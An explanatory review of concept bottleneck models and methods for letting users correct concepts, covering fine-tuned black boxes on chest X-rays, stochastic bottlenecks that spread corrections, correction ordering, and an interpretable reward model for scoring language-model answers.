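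Extra data probably doesn't explain the better starting accuracy, because the model with appended concepts was trained on the same 5,400 additional images and did worse than the black box. Laguna and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reduces overconfidence, and the fine-tuned network's predicted probabilities did match observed frequencies more closely. On the Stanford X-rays, Marcinkevičs reports an AUROC of 0.785 for the black box and 0.819 for both the post hoc and the fine-tuned model. Other methods can therefore raise starting accuracy too, and the distinctive benefit of fine-tuning for intervenability is that the network responds better to corrections.

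That response is somewhat surprising, because the probe is weak. Its average AUPR for the 13 concepts in the Boston data was only 0.17. Chance would be about 0.11 at the label frequencies of the full database, and probably less in the group's sample, because dropping uncertain labels removes mostly abnormal X-rays. The concept bottleneck reached only 0.22, so these findings are hard to predict even with many more labels. Laguna and colleagues caution that if a probe cannot predict the concepts accurately, the edited activations are likely to be spurious and may harm predictions.

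No radiologist took part in these tests either. A program made the corrections by copying the database's labels, which come from software that searches the written reports for phrases. The target, "No Finding", is one of this software's least reliable labels. When a radiologist labeled 687 of the Boston reports by hand, she or he agreed with only 38% of the software's "No Finding" labels. But Johnson and colleagues had deliberately picked reports rich in disease, so the figure for the whole database is probably much higher.

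### How the datasets define "No Finding"

The choice of target is a more serious problem. Both databases use the labeling software described in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), which marks a report "No Finding" if it has not marked any of the 12 abnormalities as present or uncertain. Since Laguna and colleagues removed the uncertain cases, the target in their tests should follow from 12 of the 13 concepts by a simple rule: an X-ray is normal if all 12 abnormalities are absent, whether or not it shows support devices, the 13th concept.

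A single correction that marks an abnormality as present therefore determines the answer. A doctor who tells the network that a patient has pneumonia already knows that the X-ray is not normal, so she gains nothing from an updated prediction. The usual argument for correcting findings, that the model may know how to combine them better than the doctor does, doesn't apply here. The tests show that the fine-tuned network can use a correction, which is a necessary step, but not that this would help with a diagnosis.

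The rule also casts doubt on one explanation of the results. Laguna and colleagues compare the post hoc model's poor response on the X-rays to its behaviour on the artificial data with missing concepts. But if the labels follow the published rule, no concept is missing from the X-ray list. It seems more likely that the individual findings are hard to predict and the black box learned some general sign of abnormality without separating pneumonia from fluid or a collapsed lung.

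A better test would use a target not computed from the concepts, such as a diagnosis confirmed by later examinations. Marcinkevičs uses the appendicitis data to motivate the method but does not include them in the experiments.

### Existing reasoning or a new input

Fine-tuning might strengthen a connection between concept and answer that the black box already had, or it might teach the last layers to accept a new kind of input.

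In the small example, the network with the logit 0.5z₂ does not use its first activation, but fine-tuning could add it as an input. The edits during fine-tuning keep moving that activation towards the true concept value, so any g that uses it will predict better. The logit might become 2z₁ + 0.5z₂. The network would then respond to corrections, but this would not show how it made its earlier predictions. Without a correction, the probability it gives this patient's true diagnosis would also fall from 0.73 to 0.27.

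Something similar probably happened with the X-rays, where the original network did not respond at all. With a linear probe, the smallest edit changes the activations only along the directions the probe uses, because any other change makes the edit larger without improving the match. The 13 concepts give at most 13 such directions. The last layers can learn to read the true labels from these directions, even if the original activations contained little information about the findings. The edits may also be easy to recognise. On artificial data, Laguna and colleagues found that many edited activations lay outside the normal range at λ = 0.4, and their main experiments used 0.8.

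The model with appended concepts is evidence against this view. It gives g a new input directly, so if fine-tuning did only that, the appended model should have worked about as well. It did worse, both with and without corrections, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The appended model receives 0.5 for every uncorrected concept, while the edited network keeps the information about those concepts in its activations. During training, each concept value had an even chance of being replaced by 0.5. If these replacements were independent, all 13 values would be 0.5 in only about one in 8,000 examples, yet the model receives this input whenever a doctor corrects nothing. A fairer version would append the probe's predictions and overwrite only the corrected ones.

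The comparison with concept bottlenecks has a similar weakness, because the fine-tuned network was trained on partly corrected lists and the bottlenecks were not. Laguna and colleagues did check whether the training method mattered. On the Boston X-rays, a bottleneck whose g was trained on true concepts responded to corrections about as well as a jointly trained one. But neither was trained on a mixture of true and predicted values, which is what a busy doctor would produce. Until someone trains a bottleneck that way, it is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from editing activations and how much from training on partly corrected lists. The distinction may not matter to a hospital that only wants a network it can correct, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to use corrections to find out how the original network reached its answers.

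Fine-tuning also doesn't make the network learn from a doctor's later corrections, each of which applies to one case and leaves the network's parameters unchanged. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) criticise the method for this in *Intervening in Black Box*, and for the extra data its probe needs. Instead, they build a concept model that imitates the black box on classes it often confuses, remove the concepts that contribute most to its errors, and train the black box to match the repaired model. This raised accuracy by up to 2.64% on standard image collections. But a program chooses which concepts to remove, so their method fixes recurring errors without letting a doctor correct the prediction for a particular patient.

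### When a network should not respond

Laguna and colleagues think that low intervenability is sometimes appropriate. If the concepts are unrelated to the answer, a well-trained network should not use them, and correcting them should change nothing. If the activations already capture the concepts almost perfectly, supplying the true values adds little, so intervenability will be low. A low score could therefore mean that the network does not use relevant concepts, that the concepts are irrelevant, or that the network already represents them correctly. The probe's accuracy helps to distinguish these cases.

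A strong response to a user's edits is also not always desirable, because the procedure cannot check whether the user's values are true. In one example, the black box mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter, and a user corrects the answer by editing attributes such as "fierce" and "timid". In another, the network correctly identifies a grizzly, and the user changes the answer to a polar bear by editing attributes in the same way. A doctor who misreads an X-ray could therefore replace a correct answer with a wrong one as easily as fix a mistake.

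## Letting one correction update related concepts

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, correcting one concept does not change the predictions for related ones. If a user tells the model that a bird is mainly yellow, the predicted probability of a yellow crown stays the same, and she has to correct the crown, the breast and the belly separately. The group's method for editing black boxes has the same limitation by design.

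In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) proposed a bottleneck that learns which concepts tend to occur together and uses a correction to one concept to update the others.

### How the stochastic model represents concepts

An ordinary bottleneck predicts one logit for each concept. The stochastic model predicts a probability distribution over all the logits η at once:

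η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)), cⱼ ~ Bernoulli(sigmoid(ηⱼ)).

N is the multivariate normal distribution. Its mean μ holds the model's best estimate of each logit. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix Σ are the variances of the logits, and the other entries measure how strongly each pair of logits varies together. A positive covariance between "mainly yellow" and "yellow crown" means that if the model has underestimated one, it has probably underestimated the other.

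To make a prediction, the model draws 100 sets of logits, turns each set into a list of zeros and ones, applies g to every list and averages the answers. These zeros and ones are hard concepts, which limit leakage. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the true concepts and the true answer. It also penalizes the off-diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹, which makes the model less likely to link two concepts on weak evidence.

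The model comes in two versions. The global version learns one covariance matrix for the whole dataset, which a user can inspect as a table of related concepts. The second version predicts a new matrix for every image. Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend the second version by default because relations between concepts can differ between images, but it offers no single table to inspect. It also has to predict 6,328 numbers per image for 112 concepts, and about 398,000 for 892 concepts.

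### How a correction spreads

Let η₁ be the logits of the concepts that the user corrects and η₂ the logits of the others. If the correction moves η₁ from its mean μ₁ to a new value η₁′, the standard formula for a normal distribution gives the new mean of the others:

μ₂′ = μ₂ + Σ₂₁Σ₁₁⁻¹(η₁′ − μ₁).

The bracketed term is the size of the correction, and Σ₂₁Σ₁₁⁻¹ converts it into the expected shift in the other logits. Their variance also shrinks, because the correction provides information about them.

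Choosing η₁′ is difficult because a user who says "present" means a probability of 1, and the logit of 1 is infinite. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the values their model had predicted in training. Here, if that percentile is 3 and the model has already predicted 4, a user who confirms the concept lowers its logit and makes every positively related concept less likely.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore allow the logits to move only towards the user's values, and only within a 99% confidence region around the model's prediction. They choose the logits in that region that make the user's values most likely. The limit prevents a single correction from overriding everything the model has inferred from the image.

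Suppose two concepts have mean logits of −1 and −0.5, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The user marks the first as present. For one concept, the 99% region extends 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, so the first logit moves from −1 to 1.58. The second moves by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06, from −0.5 to 1.56, and its probability at the mean rises from 0.38 to 0.83. The model now predicts that the second concept is present too, although the user corrected only the first. g receives the first concept as a 1.

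### Results on birds and everyday images

The main tests used the bird photographs, with 112 concepts, and CIFAR-10, for which CLIP labeled 143. Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary bottleneck that uses hard concepts, a concept embedding model, and a 2022 autoregressive model by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez. The concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers, which can carry extra information. The autoregressive model also learns how concepts are related, but it predicts them one at a time, each from the image and the earlier concepts.

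The table shows performance before any correction. Calibration error is the average gap between a concept's predicted probability and how often the concept is present, so lower is better.

| Model | Birds, accuracy | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Birds, calibration error | CIFAR-10, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard concepts | 67.7% | 69.7% | 2.44% | 4.93% |
| Concept embedding | 69.6% | 72.2% | 3.25% | 7.11% |
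| Autoregressive | 69.2% | 68.9% | 2.73% | 6.07% |
| Stochastic, global | 68.2% | 70.7% | 2.33% | 2.88% |
| Stochastic, per image | 69.9% | 71.7% | 1.85% | 2.22% |

Learning the relations between concepts made the predicted probabilities more reliable without reducing accuracy. The larger benefit was that the stochastic models improved much faster over the first few corrections. Park (2026) reran the comparison in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* and closely reproduced the published accuracies before any corrections. After five corrections on the bird dataset, the stochastic model reached 87.5% and the ordinary one 76.8%. The autoregressive model caught up only when nearly all the concepts were correct, probably because its g had been trained on true concepts.

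The autoregressive model was also slow, taking about 15 times as long as the stochastic one to predict the bird test set. But this comparison excludes the time needed for corrections. Each correction to the stochastic model requires a small optimization, which Park considers computationally demanding when there are many concepts.

The bird dataset is an unusually favourable test. Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so the 112 labels form at most 200 combinations, and correcting one label reveals a lot about the species. Patients with the same disease differ much more in their findings. On CIFAR-10, where the labels are noisier, the first few corrections in random order made the concepts more accurate but did not improve the model's answer. Vandenhirtz and colleagues did not test the model on medical images.

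### Which concept to correct first

A user with time for five corrections needs to know which concepts to correct first. In the main tests, the program always corrected the concept whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5. A concept at 0.5 has one bit of uncertainty, compared with 0.29 bits for a concept at 0.95, which the user will usually just confirm.

The order of corrections matters a great deal. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which correcting uncertain concepts first halved the error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 in random order. The paper's own bird tests suggest that order can matter more than the stochastic update. For an ordinary bottleneck, correcting uncertain concepts first raised accuracy, averaged over all 112 corrections, from 89.3% to 95.5%. Switching to the global stochastic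 model then raised it to only 96.7%, though this average understates the model's advantage over the first few corrections, where it is largest.

The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, since a wrong concept with a probability of 0.99 will be checked last. The rule also doesn't account for how much a concept affects the answer or whether the user can judge it. If the model is uncertain about a finding because the scan is blurry, the doctor may be just as uncertain. Chen and Zhao (2026) point out in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* that studies of such rules have found none that is best in every setting.

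### Whether the update is the right size

Park objects that the stochastic model's update is a heuristic. When a user marks a concept as present, its exact logit is still unknown. An exact update would average over every possible logit, weighting each by how plausible it is given the user's answer. That calculation has no closed form, so Vandenhirtz and colleagues use a single logit value instead.

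In the example with two concepts, an exact update would move the first logit's mean from −1 to only about −0.41, and the second's from −0.5 to −0.03. The second concept's probability at the mean would rise from 0.38 to 0.49, far short of the rule's 0.83. The rule also moves a single corrected logit by 2.58 standard deviations whatever the model predicted beforehand. Confirming a confident prediction can therefore shift the other concepts as much as correcting a mistake, although it should hardly affect them.

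Park's alternative assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden classes, each with its own typical combination of concepts, such as "black all over". A correction makes the classes that fit it more likely, and the model computes this update exactly. Five corrections brought this model to 96.9% on the birds. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, the stochastic model's accuracy dropped after the first few corrections, while Park's model steadily improved. Averaged over all the corrections, the stochastic model still beat the ordinary bottleneck on both datasets.

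Park attributes the difference to exact updating. The example makes that plausible, but the two models also represent concepts differently, and a set of typical combinations suits the bird labels, which have at most 200 combinations. The confidence region may not matter much. Hoffmann and colleagues compared four ways of setting the corrected logit and found that none was best overall. Using a probability very close to 0 or 1 often worked just as well.

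An update that spreads corrections also spreads mistakes, so if the user in the example is wrong about the first concept, she will probably make the second wrong as well. Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method accounts for the model's uncertainty but not the user's. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that imperfect corrections are much less useful even without spreading, using an ordinary bottleneck on an artificial task about robots. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised accuracy from 84% to 95% with perfect corrections, to 90% with corrections from the benchmark's expert, and to 85% with corrections from a language model.

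### Unfamiliar images and information outside the concepts

Chen and Zhao compared the stochastic model with five others, including their own, which uses a causal graph of the concepts. On ordinary test data, all six models responded similarly to corrections. One dataset was a small simulated network for medical diagnosis, the closest any of these tests came to a clinical problem.

The models differed much more on unfamiliar images. When Chen and Zhao turned photographs of faces upside down, the models' accuracy on facial attributes fell from over 85% to about 50%. After two corrections, the causal model was 24% ahead of the next best. Its graph doesn't depend on the image, whereas the stochastic model starts from logits predicted from the upside-down face. Moving a model to a hospital with different scanners could cause a milder version of this problem. But someone has to supply the graph,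 which may be hard for a disease that doctors only partly understand.

The causal model also treats a correction as if someone had physically changed the concept, so the correction affects only that concept's consequences. The stochastic model's approach seems more suitable for fixing mistakes, because learning that a patient has lung cancer makes it more likely that she smokes, even though cancer does not cause smoking.

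In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) found that the stochastic model's logits held about as much information beyond the concepts as an ordinary bottleneck's. Most of this information cannot reach the answer, however, because g receives only zeros and ones. In one set of artificial scenes, the listed concepts revealed little about the shape that the models had to name. The ordinary bottleneck was right every time, presumably through leakage, while the stochastic model was right 30% of the time. The lower score arguably better reflects what the concepts reveal, though a hospital might well prefer the more accurate model.

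In these tests, corrections sometimes made the ordinary bottleneck perform worse, but the stochastic model largely avoided this. A model that Almudévar and colleagues trained to remove the extra information responded even better to corrections on the birds and CIFAR-10. On animal photographs, where there was little extra information, all the models responded almost identically.

### Adding unnamed variables

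Blocking leakage lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Vogt's group with Oxford and Cambridge, kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. The stochastic model's accuracy fell to 49.0%, compared with 64.8% for a black box. With 9 of the 85 animal attributes, the stochastic model reached 68.4%, compared with 92.5% for the black box.

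To fix this, Marcou and colleagues add 20 unnamed variables, similar to the unnamed features in the appendicitis model. They put the named concepts and unnamed variables into the same normal distribution, so correcting a named concept also updates the unnamed variables related to it. The appendicitis model instead used an adversary to keep information about the named concepts out of its unnamed features. Accuracy rose to 68.2% on the birds and 91.8% on the animals, and correcting all 22 bird concepts raised bird accuracy above 90%.

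The unnamed variables can still make corrections useless. With 500 of them, correcting concepts barely changed the model's accuracy unless training also penalized wrong predictions made after all the named concepts had been corrected. With this penalty, corrections worked about as well as they did with 20 unnamed variables. But the penalty applies only when every named concept has been corrected, and Verghese and colleagues found in other models that such training still left many partial corrections harmful. Marcou and colleagues also caution that the learned covariance between named and unnamed variables may be weak, in which case a correction would hardly update the unnamed ones.

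### Upgrading a model that is already in use

A hospital that already has a concept bottleneck model may not want to train a new one. Hoffmann and colleagues freeze the existing model, use its predicted logits as the means, and train only a small module that predicts the covariance. Training this module on the bird dataset took 740 seconds, compared with 8,134 for the full stochastic model. The method still requires training images with concept labels.

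The upgraded model reached 68.4% before corrections, one percentage point more than the original. It also responded clearly better to corrections, although the full stochastic model gained more from the first few. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained the module on partly corrected lists. That version overtook the full model after about 20 corrections, but training it took 14,084 seconds, longer than training the full model from scratch.

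Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues think this would be useful for medical devices, because a regulator may have approved the original model and retraining could invalidate that approval. The module changes some predictions even before anyone makes a correction, so a regulator would presumably want to assess it separately before doctors used it. So far, the evidence comes only from the bird photographs.

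### Scoring a language model's answers

The group has also used concept bottlenecks outside medicine. Developers train language models partly on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Most reward models are black boxes, so it is hard to tell whether an answer scores well because it is correct or because it is long.

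Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, a collaboration with Cambridge, base the score on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

r(x, y) = w(x) · c(x, y).

Here c holds the answer's ten concept scores, and w holds their weights, which depend on the prompt. The model predicts that people will prefer y to another answer y′ with probability sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

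Suppose that for a programming question, correctness has a weight of 2 and verbosity a weight of −0.5. One answer scores 1 point higher than the other on correctness, 2 points higher on verbosity, and the same on everything else. Its reward is 2 − 1 = 1 point higher, so the predicted probability that people prefer it is 0.73. A developer can see that correctness outweighed the extra length. The concept scores follow a normal distribution, as in the stochastic model, but this model treats them as independent, so correcting "correctness" would leave "helpfulness" unchanged.

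Labeling ten concepts for every pair of answers is expensive, so the method chooses which labels to request. It estimates each label's expected information gain by comparing several plausible versions of the model:

entropy of their average prediction − average entropy of their predictions.

If every version gives a probability of 0.5, the gain is zero because the versions already agree. If half give 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits because the label would show which half is right.

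Laguna and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. The model learned the concepts faster than with randomly chosen labels and predicted preferences about equally well. Requesting the labels with the highest variance made little difference, so uncertainty alone is less useful for choosing which labels to request than for choosing which concepts to correct. The advantage disappeared when they represented the text with Llama 3, a newer language model that they suspect had been trained on the dataset.

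GPT-4o, rather than people, judged which answer was better on each concept, and Laguna and colleagues calculated the overall preference label as a weighted sum of those judgements. As with "No Finding" on the chest X-rays, the concepts determine the label by construction, so the experiment cannot show whether these ten concepts explain what people prefer. The paper reports no language model trained on this reward and no test in which a person corrected the concepts.
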